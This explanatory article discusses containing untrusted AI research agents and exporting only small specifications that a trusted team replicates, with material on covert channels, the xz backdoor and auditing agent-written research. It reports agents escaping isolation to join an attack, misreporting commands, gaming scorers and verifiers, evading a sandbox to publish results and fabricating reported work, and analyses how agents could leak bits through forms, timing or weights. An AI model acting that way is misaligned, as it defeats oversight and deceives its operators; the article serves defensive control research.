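# Independent replication in a trusted environment as a filter on exported research claims

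## Contained research agents and the two ways to use their findings

Independent replication in a trusted environment is a strategy for using research by AI agents whose work their operator does not trust. The agents run their experiments in a contained environment, a computing environment with no open connection to the outside. When they report a finding, the operator lets out only a specification, a short description meant to be enough for someone else to run the experiment from scratch. The specification goes to a trusted environment, which has separate hardware, software, data and staff that the contained agents have never been able to alter. The staff there rebuild the experiment, run it and pass on their own result. Alternatively, the operator can take out what the agents made, check it as well as possible, and use it directly.

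### What research agents do

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. Machine learning experiments are computer programs, so an agent can carry out the whole research cycle. It proposes a change to how a model learns, writes the code, trains a model, analyses the measurements and writes a report.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes such work in detail. The company ran two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, for two weeks on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest fixes the model and the data, but entrants may change the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its errors) and some related settings. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs,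 beat the human baseline, and produced scripts, configuration files, run logs and notebooks of their thoughts. Staff intervened about a hundred times, mostly to check what an agent was doing.

Ten thousand run logs are too many to read by hand, so the company relied on agents to summarise the work, and the summaries were sometimes wrong. Claude reported that, in one phase of the work, Codex had not repeated its results with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Codex had done so, but Claude missed the files because of how Codex named them. In a few cases Claude also reported Codex's results as worse than they were. An operator therefore has reason to doubt an agent's report even without suspecting bad intent.

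### Why seal the agents off, and why doubt them afterwards

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and found that roughly 7% misreported some of the commands the agents had run. All the cases they saw were small-scale. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

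OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced stricter isolation for research workloads that execute code written by models. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* went further and described offline environments for training and evaluating the company's most advanced models. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Security specialists had already said in Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models most capable of hacking.

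Containment limits what agents can reach, but it doesn't make their reports true. The agents in the July incident wanted to fool an automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This is somewhat reassuring, but a human reviewer would have read the same altered transcripts. The investigators also had far too much material to read unaided. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not believe this agent had deceived them, but could not confirm it. An operator who uses untrusted agents to check untrusted work will keep facing this problem, and replication in a trusted environment is one attempt to solve it.

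### A claim about a learning-rate schedule

Suppose contained agents claim that a changed learning-rate schedule lets a one-billion-parameter language model reach the same loss with 8% less compute. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment during training, and the schedule determines how that rate rises and falls. If the model and the amount of text per step stay the same, every step uses the same amount of compute, so the claim amounts to 8% fewer steps, such as 18,400 instead of the 20,000 needed with the usual schedule.

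Many schedules hold the rate steady for most of the run and lower it to zero in a final phase called the cooldown. One family of cooldowns follows the formula

η(s) = η_max × (1 − s)^p

where η_max is the peak rate, s is the fraction of the cooldown already completed, and p is an exponent. With p = 1 the rate falls in a straight line. With p = 1.5 it drops faster at first and flattens out towards the end. Let the usual schedule have a straight-line cooldown over the last 20% of training, and let the agents' version use p = 1.5 over the last 40%.

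The numbers are invented, but this kind of claim is realistic. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues found that some cooldown shapes consistently produce better models than others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a close real parallel, in which an internal model working on the same public contest as Prime Intellect's agents devised a power-law cooldown, PowerCool, that brought a significant improvement. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal messaging service, but the model got around its sandbox restrictions and submitted them to the contest's public code repository.

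OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. A series of record entries, falling from 3,030 steps to 2,890, cited it as a source, including one from Prime Intellect's Claude agent. OpenAI does not say whether these entrants copied the model's code or took the idea and wrote their own. The difference hardly matters in a contest, but it matters a great deal to an operator who distrusts the model, because only copying puts the model's own work into use.

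### What can leave the contained environment

Agents who have tested the new schedule hold a good deal more than a claim. In rough order of size, the operator could let out:

- the trained weights, which for a model of one billion parameters fill about two gigabytes at two bytes each;
- the dataset, if the agents collected, filtered or generated the training text;
- the logs and transcripts, which record the loss at each step and the commands the agents ran;
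- the code, including the training script and any libraries the agents changed;
- the full report, with its figures, its argument and its account of what failed;
- a specification of a page or less, giving the hypothesis, the settings and the procedure.

Everything on the list except the specification is an artifact, meaning something the agents made that someone outside would run, train on or rely on. Code and weights are the most obviously dangerous, because using them means running something that untrusted agents wrote or trained. Passive files can be dangerous too. OpenAI applies its stricter isolation to software that an attacker could compromise just by having it process a model's outputs, and a program that parses logs or draws loss curves fits that description. A sandbox also can't prevent a long report from persuading its reader.

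The kind of check that is possible also depends on what the operator lets out. Reproduction means running the original code and data again. If the trusted side runs the agents' training script and gets the same loss curve, this shows that the agents did not make up the curve. But if the script leaks some of the test text into the training text, whether by mistake or on purpose, the reproduction will show the same false gain. Replication means rebuilding the experiment from its description and running that. A team that writes its own script has no reason to repeat the leak, though it may well make other mistakes or miss a detail on which the effect depended. Replication can therefore lead to false rejection, where the operator discards a true finding because the trusted side failed to get it to work.

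### The strategy step by step

No laboratory appears to have published or deployed the complete procedure. Its parts have precedents, and put together they would run roughly as follows.

The agents begin by filling in a schema, a fixed form that lists the fields a specification may contain and the values each field may take. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a partial model for restricting output in this way, though it deals with verifying computing between rival organisations that distrust each other, not with AI research agents. It proposes a secure environment that examines one organisation's confidential records and releases to the other only a disclosure in a format both agreed beforehand, with repeated computation as a safeguard. A schema for experiments on training schedules might look like this, shown with the agents' entries for the 8% claim.

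| Field | Permitted values | Agents' entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | eight sizes, from 100 million to 10 billion parameters | 1 billion |
| Optimizer | four standard choices | AdamW |
| Peak learning rate | 32 preset values | 0.0003 |
| Shape of the cooldown | eight named curves | power law |
| Exponent p | 0.25 to 4, in steps of 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Share of training spent in cooldown | 5% to 80%, in steps of 5 points | 40% |
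| Claimed saving in compute | 1% to 32%, in whole numbers | 8% |

A trusted reader then checks the form. A simple program can confirm that every entry comes from the permitted list, but a person has to judge whether the experiment is safe to run and worth the money. That judgment is easy for a cooldown curve. Findings that do not fit into a handful of fields need some free text, and each added sentence makes the form harder for the reader to check.

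Next, a trusted team writes its own code from the form, without seeing the agents' code. The form omits some details, such as how much text the model processes at each step or how quickly the learning rate climbs at the start. The team fills these gaps with its own usual settings. It could ask the agents instead, but each answer would be another message out of the contained environment and would need the same scrutiny as the form.

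Before anything runs, the trusted side chooses the data, the seeds and the pass mark. Choosing its own data guards against an effect that exists only on text the agents picked. Results vary somewhat between seeds even when nothing else changes, so anyone who tries many seeds and reports the best can mistake luck for a discovery. Fixing several seeds in advance guards against this, and the contest that Prime Intellect entered requires results to clear a statistical noise floor for the same reason. For the 8% claim, the team might train with the new schedule for 19,000 steps and with the usual one for 20,000, using five seeds each. The claim passes if the new schedule's average final loss is lower by more than variation between seeds would explain. Passing requires a saving of only 5%, so a real but somewhat exaggerated effect can still get through.

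The team then runs the experiment and the baseline (the usual schedule) in the same code and with the same care. Careful tuning is easy to neglect. Prime Intellect observed that its agents did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, so they gave up on promising methods too early. A carelessly tuned baseline, by contrast, makes a worthless change look like progress.

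Finally, the trusted side releases only its own result. If the new schedule passes, the organisation learns that a power-law cooldown saved at least 5% of the compute on the trusted team's data, and it receives that team's code for the cooldown. The agents' script, trained model and logs stay in the contained environment, and their figure of 8% is not shared beyond the form.

### Three views of the strategy

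People disagree about whether this is a sensible way to treat the agents' work. Some think the operator should export only the specification, because a small form can carry little information besides the finding. Others think the operator should export the artifact and check it, since inspection and testing can catch a good deal and throwing away working code and trained models wastes much of what the agents achieved. A third group is more sceptical about the re-run itself, because a pass shows that an effect appeared under the trusted team's conditions, but not that it will hold at a larger scale or why the agents reported this finding and withheld another.

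Much of the disagreement is about questions on which evidence exists: how much a short text can influence the people who act on it, how often a competent team can rebuild a result from its description alone, and how many true findings that team would reject by mistake. The re-runs also take compute and reviewers' time, perhaps more than the findings are worth. Some results may be impossible to remake from a specification, such as a trained model whose whole value lies in its weights.

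## The case for exporting only a specification

The argument for exporting only a specification is that it limits how much the agents can influence the outside world. Anyone who reads, runs or trains on something the agents made gives them a way to affect that world, and a larger object gives them more room to do it. An operator who can't tell whether the agents are honest can still count the possible messages a specification's format allows. If the format allows only a few, the agents have few ways to steer events, however capable they are.

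### The confinement problem

The idea goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who gives private data to a service program that someone else wrote. The program might do its job badly, or do it well and secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but the customer can at least complain about wrong outputs, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

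Some leaks are easy to block, such as a service writing the data into its owner's files. It is harder to stop the service from encoding data in the bill that the owner has to receive. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program can read the pattern by watching how fast the machine runs. Lampson called a path like this, which nobody meant for communication, a covert channel. Noise slows such a channel but doesn't close it, because a suitable code will still get the message through.

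His full remedy was to let the customer determine in advance everything the service puts into these channels. The operating system would enforce the rule, if necessary by slowing the service down. Since this could be inefficient, Lampson offered a less demanding alternative for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting the amount. He estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted form could carry only "a few bits or tens of bits".

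A specification is like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem. The operator can't block it without losing the finding, but can restrict its form. Lampson's customer fears that secrets will get out, whereas an operator of research agents mainly fears that the agents will influence people and machines outside. The same restriction works for both, because the agents can exert influence through the form only by choosing among the permitted messages.

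### Counting the possible messages

If S is the set of permitted messages and |S| is the number of messages in it, one message carries at most

C = log₂ |S| bits.

A choice between two messages is one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of possible messages. In a schema whose fields allow n₁, n₂, …, n_k values, the number of possible forms is the product of these numbers, so the capacity is a sum:

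C = log₂ n₁ + log₂ n₂ + … + log₂ n_k

The form for the learning-rate claim had seven fields, with 8, 4, 32, 8, 16, 16 and 32 permitted values. Its capacity was 3 + 2 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 26 bits, so it could be filled in about 67 million ways. Many findings need more detail. A schema with 40 fields of 16 values each has a capacity of 40 × 4 = 160 bits, the same as 20 characters of plain text at eight bits a character.

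Free text can carry far more information. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues count a typical answer of 1,083 tokens as roughly 18,000 bits, or about 17 bits a token. At that rate, a 400-token description, less than a page long, carries up to 6,800 bits. They also estimate the weights of a leading model at about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

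| What leaves the contained environment | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Seven-field form for the learning-rate claim | 26 bits |
| Form with 40 fields of 16 values | 160 bits |
| Free text of 400 tokens | up to about 6,800 bits |
| Weights of the one-billion-parameter model (two gigabytes) | 16 billion bits |
| One terabyte of weights | 8 trillion bits |

The figure for free text may look too pessimistic, because ordinary prose is predictable and so carries much less than 17 bits a token. Rinberg and colleagues report that compression software built on language models can shrink Wikipedia articles to about 10% of their original size. An operator might therefore assume that agents who write normal-looking reports are sending only a fraction of the maximum.

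Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) explains why averages of this kind are a poor basis for security. Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a program's output reveals about a secret input. Suppose two programs each receive a random 64-bit secret. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and 1 otherwise. The nine-bit program always outputs the last nine bits. The all-or-nothing program reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while someone who sees the nine-bit program's output has only a one in 2⁵⁵ chance of guessing the rest. Yet the all-or-nothing program looks slightly safer by the usual measure, which averages over all cases, because it leaks about 8.2 bits rather than nine.

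Smith proposed measuring leakage by how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits. When a program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, the measure equals the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which is the capacity formula above.

An untrusted agent could behave like the all-or-nothing program and send a thousand unimportant reports followed by one that matters. The operator should therefore count every message that the rules permit, including those no agent has ever sent. The resulting limit doesn't depend on estimates of the agents' abilities or motives. Rinberg and colleagues attribute the same advantage to Ryan Greenblatt's proposal for protecting model weights from theft. If the only wire out of a machine carries 100 gigabytes a day, an attacker who fully controls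 the machine still can't remove more than that in a day.

### A year of exports

Capacity adds up over repeated exports. If the agents send out 50 forms a day, each with 40 fields of 16 possible values, the forms can carry 2.92 million bits in a year. Copying out a terabyte of weights at this rate would take about 2.7 million years, so the operator need not worry about weight theft through the forms. But 2.92 million bits is 365 kilobytes, which is enough for a long document or a compact program if someone outside pieced it together. Replacing each form with 400 tokens of free text would raise the yearly total to about 124 million bits.

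These totals are worst cases, and a series of messages may convey much less. Smith compares guessing a password with searching for a number. Each reply is a single bit in both cases, "right" or "wrong" for the password and "higher" or "lower" for the number. Ten password guesses have only 11 possible outcomes (a hit on one of the ten tries, or ten misses), while ten well-chosen comparisons have 1,024. So the full total applies when each message builds on the earlier ones, and an operator who can't rule out coordination between agents has to assume the full total.

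Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, studied this danger in a simplified setting, where an Oracle is an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They assumed the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and will give any answer that would eventually cause its users to release it. One of their designs, the low-bandwidth Oracle, must choose its answer from a list that the designers have checked for such answers. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that.

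Even with a safe list, the Oracle must optimize only the reward for its next answer. If it also optimizes later rewards, it may give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. Several Oracles could do the same. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10. They might ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each Oracle stays within its limit, yet the two halves may form a dangerous 10-bit message. In the notation of Armstrong and O'Rourke, the list L can be safe while the list of pairs, L × L, is not. The designers can avoid this if they can verify the first half, reward the Oracle and shut it down before asking for the second.

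Research claims are well suited to this sort of checking. In one of the paper's examples, an Oracle picks the most promising project from a list of research proposals. The users fund that project and another picked at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. A trusted team follows a similar rule if it re-runs one experiment before reading the next form. If it receives 50 forms every morning instead, it isn't following that rule and should treat them as one message of 8,000 bits.

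The condition on motives is harder to meet. Research agents work on long projects and leave files for one another, and in the July incident hundreds of them cooperated on a task nobody had assigned. The value of K is also unknown. The 5-bit limit is only an illustration, and a 160-bit form far exceeds it. The low-bandwidth Oracle is therefore a good reason to keep forms small and settle claims one at a time, but it doesn't show that any particular size is safe.

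### Why a retrained model depends on the agents only through the form

A trusted team that receives a 26-bit form may go on to train a model with a billion parameters, but the model gives the agents no more room than the form did. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory by which processing a message can't add information about where the message came from.

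Let A stand for everything in the contained environment, including the agents' code, their data and whatever they intend. Let M be the form, R everything the trusted side brings to the experiment (seeds, data, code and machines), and W the newly trained model. Training turns M and R into W. If R is independent of A and M, then

I(A; W) ≤ I(A; M) ≤ log₂ |S|

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that knowing Y tells someone about X. The proof takes two lines. The information that the form and the new model together give about A can be split up in two ways:

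I(A; M) + I(A; W | M) = I(A; W) + I(A; M | W)

The vertical bar means "given that one already knows". Someone who already knows the form can learn from the new model only about the trusted side's own contribution, so I(A; W | M) is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(A; W) is at most I(A; M).

The same point holds without any averaging. If the trusted side's seeds, data and code are fixed and training is deterministic, each form leads to exactly one trained model. The seven-field form can therefore produce at most 67 million models, and the agents can choose only among those. If the operator had exported the agents' two-gigabyte weights file instead, the agents could have set all 16 billion bits. A model trained outside may still have flaws, but they will come from the trusted side's materials or from a setting that the reader could see on the form.

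All this depends on R being independent of what happens in the contained environment. In practice the operator has to secure several things:

- **Seeds.** The trusted side must draw its own. A field for a 32-bit seed would add 32 bits to the form, and the agents could try out many seeds inside and recommend one that happens to give the model a flaw they want.
- **Data.** The agents must have had no hand in writing, filtering or ordering the training text. Otherwise the dataset is a second and much wider route into the new model, and models can pick up hidden traits from data that look harmless.
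- **Code and machines.** This includes libraries, compilers and coding assistants. If the team asks another copy of the untrusted model to write the training script, that copy can put in whatever it likes.
- **The export schedule.** Agents who can choose the minute of the day at which a form leaves gain about 10.5 bits a form, since a day has 1,440 minutes. The operator can prevent this by sending forms at fixed times and sending a blank one when there is nothing to report. Blank forms then count as one more permitted message.

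Staff also remember what they have read. If earlier forms influenced the trusted team's code or its choice of data, the limit on the information that could reach the newest model is the combined capacity of all the forms so far. After a year of 40-field forms, that is 2.9 million bits instead of 160. This is still a tiny fraction of the size of a weights file, but the protection weakens as the two sides keep working together.

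### What the re-run adds

Capacity limits don't stop the agents from lying. An operator who accepted the forms on trust would pass every false claim on to the rest of the organisation, and any of the 67 million possible forms could reach anyone there. When a trusted team re-runs the experiments, later users see only that team's results, and only for the claims that passed.

Later users don't receive the agents' claimed saving from the learning-rate form, which leaves six fields totalling 21 bits, or about 2.1 million combinations of settings. If one combination in a thousand beats the usual schedule by the required margin, only about 2,100 different findings can reach later users, which reduces the capacity to about 11 bits. Again by the data-processing inequality, the trusted team can add its own measurements and charts without increasing that capacity.

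The reduction from 21 bits to 11 is small compared with the difference in size between a form and a weights file. The more important effect is that nearly all the remaining messages are true. The agents can persuade later users to adopt a worthless schedule only if luck or an error gets it past the test, though they can still choose which true findings to report. In Lampson's terms, the small form limits leaks, and the re-run offers some protection against bad work, for which he had no general remedy.

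The people who carry out the re-run get much less protection than later users, because they are exposed to all of S and not only the part that passed. The reader sees the false claims as well as the true ones, and the team has to build and run what the form describes before anyone knows whether it works. The trusted machines also run computations that the agents chose. If an experiment is itself dangerous, a failed result comes too late to help, so the reader has to reject it beforehand.

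Lampson's rule was that if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the called program must also be confined. A similar precaution for research claims would be to let only a few people handle unverified forms, and to confine any AI model that helps read them. Publishing a list of the failed claims would undo the benefit, since everyone would then see all of S.

### Rebuilding software from source

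Programmers face a similar choice whenever they install software. They can accept a finished program from its developers or build it themselves from the human-readable source code. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) defines a build as reproducible if building the software twice under the same conditions gives the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then rebuild a program and compare the result with the copy the developers distribute. This is reproduction rather than replication, because the outsiders start from the original code.

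A rebuild is only as trustworthy as the tools that carry it out. The programmer Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable file, can contain a backdoor that it copies into every new version of itself. The compiler's source code can be clean, so reading it won't reveal the backdoor. David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built with an earlier copy of itself, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a different, trusted compiler, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again. If this second output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, and certain other assumptions hold, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code.

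An attacker now has to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. Wheeler adds on his page about the method that the trusted compiler can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. He also warns that a pass shows only that the compiler's source accurately describes what it does, and the source may still describe something harmful. A successful replication has the same limitation, since a true finding can still be a bad one to use.

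### What a rebuild would have kept out of XZ Utils

The attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression programs that many Linux systems include, shows how much protection a rebuild offers. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful contributor and became a maintainer of the project. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers without logging in. Freund (2024) disclosed the backdoor on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after noticing that remote logins had become strangely slow.

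The attacker hid most of the backdoor's code in the project's public source repository, disguised as damaged and compressed test files. The script that activated it was only in the release archives, the packages of source code that Jia Tan prepared by hand for distributors, so a build from the public repository never ran the script. When a distributor built XZ Utils from one of these archives, the script unpacked the test files and linked their contents into the compression library.

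| Part of the attack | Location | Effect of a rebuild from the public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Altered build script | Release archives only | Excludes it |
| Test files with the backdoor code | Public repository | Keeps them, but nothing activates them |
| Feature for choosing functions at start-up, which the backdoor used as its way in | Public repository | Keeps it; the feature has ordinary uses |
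| Stray full stop that disables a sandbox check | Public repository | Keeps it, and it takes effect in builds that use the affected file |

Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, states in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) that the malicious test files are harmless without the missing script. The extra full stop, however, did harm without that script. XZ Utils checks during the build for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The full stop made this check fail every time, so the program ran without that protection. Velvindron (2024), replying to Freund's message, traced the sabotage to a change Jia Tan made two days after the first backdoored release. Collin, in his later review of the project's history for Tukaani, found the full stop in CMakeLists.txt, a file of build instructions in the public repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program with that file would have reproduced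 the sabotage.

Few distributors routinely used the public source. In *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) examined about 61 important Debian packages and found that only 10 relied directly on the archive that the hosting platform generates from the repository. They point out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. The rebuilder gets the same backdoored file as everyone else. In the learning-rate example, a team that re-ran the agents' own script would have the same problem.

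Malka tested whether a comparison would have caught the backdoor. He built the compromised version on NixOS, a Linux distribution, once from the release archive and once from the public repository, and the two libraries were identical. The backdoor had stayed dormant because the script checked for signs of a Debian or Red Hat style build and found none. The libraries differed only after Malka set a variable to imitate such a build, which made the one from the release archive about 48 kilobytes larger. A comparison can therefore miss an attack that activates only under particular conditions. A distributor who used the library built from the repository would have been safe from this backdoor under any conditions, without having to detect it. The specification strategy relies on the same substitution, because the trusted side uses its own version whether or not it finds anything wrong with the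 agents' version.

*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) shows that a sandbox isolating the phases of a build from one another would have kept the backdoor out of the library, as rebuilding would have. The sandbox approach accepts the supplied archive and limits what it can do, much as an operator might accept the agents' code and run it in a sandbox.

A short form also leaves far less room for hidden material than a software repository does. The extra 48 kilobytes in Malka's library come to about 390,000 bits, which would fill about 2,460 forms of 160 bits each, or 49 days of exports at 50 a day. Someone on the trusted side would then have to collect those forms, decode them and run the result, as the altered build script did with the test files. A team that writes its own code from each form has no reason to do this. The stray full stop is more worrying, because it was a single character and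 needed no decoding. The equivalent in a specification would be one permitted but harmful setting, which a careful team would reproduce.

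## The case for exporting the artifact and checking it

Distributors who built XZ Utils from its public repository lost nothing by ignoring the release archive, because the repository held the whole program. But a specification of a research project leaves out most of what the agents learned while getting the experiment to work, and a trusted team may never recover a detail the result depends on. An operator might therefore prefer to export the code, data, logs and weights and check them, which often takes far less time than redoing the work. An agent's own description of its work may also be the least reliable of its outputs.

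### Descriptions that don't match the work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine leading agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each problem, the agent started from a scientist's paper, with its code and data, and had to write a follow-up that met the scientist's conditions. An AI judge then compared the new papers with the agents' code and logs. It failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The count depends on the judge, since twice as many papers passed when Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of them with a model from another company.

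Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

Under the specification strategy, mistakes like these could lead the trusted team to reject a true finding. Suppose the agents' successful cooldown had an exponent of 2.5, but they copied 1.5 onto the form from another run. The trusted team would test 1.5 and see no gain. Someone with the logs could find the right run in minutes.

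Checking was also quick. The 135 papers took about 1,943 hours to produce and 63 hours to grade, or roughly 14 hours to produce each paper and 28 minutes to grade it. A replication wouldn't have to repeat the agents' failed attempts, so the saving is smaller than these figures suggest, but reading a log will nearly always be faster than training a model.

### Certificates

A check is most complete when the artifact is a certificate, meaning that anyone can prove the claim by checking the artifact alone. For example, someone can show that 8,051 is not prime by providing the factors 83 and 97. The recipient only has to multiply them, whether or not the sender is honest and however long the factors took to find.

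Formal proofs have the same property. They are written in a language that a program called a proof assistant can read, and the program accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the purest case of built-in verification, because no AI critic has to judge the result.

An explicit construction is another kind of certificate. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that looked for a short quantum circuit to prepare a state used in error correction. The best published circuits had either 44 gates in eight layers or 45 gates in seven. The agent found one with 44 gates in six layers, for about $20 in model usage. A separate program checked the circuit without using the agent's notes or reasoning, by simulating its effect on all 2²³ (about 8.4 million) components of the quantum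 state.

A certificate is only as reliable as the verifier that checks it. Agents in Ganesan's project exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of work. In three later runs, the system chose its own problems and wrote its own verifiers. It tested each verifier on cases with known answers, had another agent attack it, and had a further agent check the final result without seeing the verifier. None of these checks caught that one agent-written score pointed in the wrong direction. A trusted person therefore has to write the verifier, or at least understand exactly what it tests.

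Checking an artifact can be a small job even when the artifact is huge. If a formal proof has a million lines and its theorem has five, a trusted reader only needs to understand those five lines and the definitions behind them. The proof assistant checks the rest. The operator can then delete the proof and release only the theorem, which brings the export back to the size of a specification. The proof assistant should run on an isolated machine, like any program that reads the agents' files.

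### Recomputing a training run

Most machine learning results come without a certificate. For example, nothing in a weights file proves that a particular script produced it. But the operator can rerun the script with the same seeds and starting weights and compare the two files, much as Malka did with the compression library. If they match bit for bit, the script and its inputs fully account for the weights.

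Outsiders seldom have what they need to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, nearly all built on language models, and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the necessary seeds or execution records. The operator of a contained environment is better placed because it can record the seeds, the data and every command as the work happens.

Hardware can also make results harder to replicate. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order may depend on which part of the chip finishes first or how many requests the machine handles together.

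In training, each step builds on the one before, so tiny differences can grow until the final weights look quite different. When a finished model writes text, a difference in the last digit can change which of two almost equally likely words it picks, and the texts diverge from there. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of operations and using identical chips and software, though this usually slows the computation somewhat.

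An operator who can't get an exact match has to accept small differences, and the agents can hide things in them. If the comparison ignores the last bit of each weight, a model with a billion parameters has a billion unchecked bits, enough to fill 6.25 million 160-bit forms. The agents may have no way to turn those bits into harmful behaviour, but the comparison can't rule that out. The operator could avoid the problem by keeping the recomputed weights and discarding the agents' file, but only after a complete re-run.

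Spot checks take less compute than repeating the whole training run. Suppose the agents save the model's state after each of 100 stretches of training, and the operator recomputes five stretches chosen at random after the run. This takes about 5% of the compute used in the original training. The operator has a 68% chance of catching the agents if they tampered with 20 stretches, but only a 5% chance if they tampered with one. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the training script is sound, because rerunning the script repeats its faults.

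### Comparing claims with code and logs

Somebody therefore has to check that the script does what the agents claim. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists many ways it might not. The reported result may be a fixed number in the code. The method may be missing, or present but never used, and the data may be synthetic when the report names a real dataset. Reading the code can expose such faults but can't show that this code produced the reported results. Running the code can test that, but it may produce the right numbers by the wrong method. The paper's auditing system, ReAgent, both reads and runs the code.

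Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of 188 agent-written repositories from their study, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. An operator who exports everything wouldn't have that problem.

Audits of this kind can produce few false alarms. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues ran an AI auditor on 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine learning conference. It found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, or 10% if trivial ones are included. These figures don't measure how many faults the auditor missed, which matters more to an operator who distrusts the agents.

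Searching the agent's files for a number does not reliably trace it to its source, because misattributed numbers are in the files too. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Their own program also tests whether the words around a number point to one particular result, using similar numbers as decoys. It certified 85 claims, only 23% of those it examined, and human reviewers agreed that 78 of the 85 were traceable. Most of the uncertified claims turned out to be traceable too, so an operator who treated every uncertified number as false would discard much sound work.

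In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) restate research claims as explicit rules, such as "method A beats method B on these four datasets", and use a program to test them against the reported results. The program caught all 553 errors that the researchers had inserted into tables and raised no false alarms on 19 correct examples. Two AI judges given the same evidence caught 342 and 319 of the errors. The program also led the researchers to two real mistakes in published papers, which those papers' authors confirmed. However, the researchers could express only 54 of the 243 claims in their collection as rules tied to evidence.

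The main weakness of these comparisons is that the agents produced everything being compared. Carelessness leaves contradictions between an agent's report, code and logs, but a deceptive agent can make them agree. Ganesan's system partly addresses this by having a protected core record the agents' tool calls, so it never relies on their account of what they ran. An operator could do the same in a contained environment, provided the agents can't access the recorder.

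### AI reviewers and the CRED benchmark

AI reviewers can look for errors that no fixed rule covers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study how reliable these reviewers are in economics. Their project used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far too many to review by hand. They developed a classification of errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark that measures an AI reviewer's recall, the share of true errors it detects. They compared 80 reviewer configurations.

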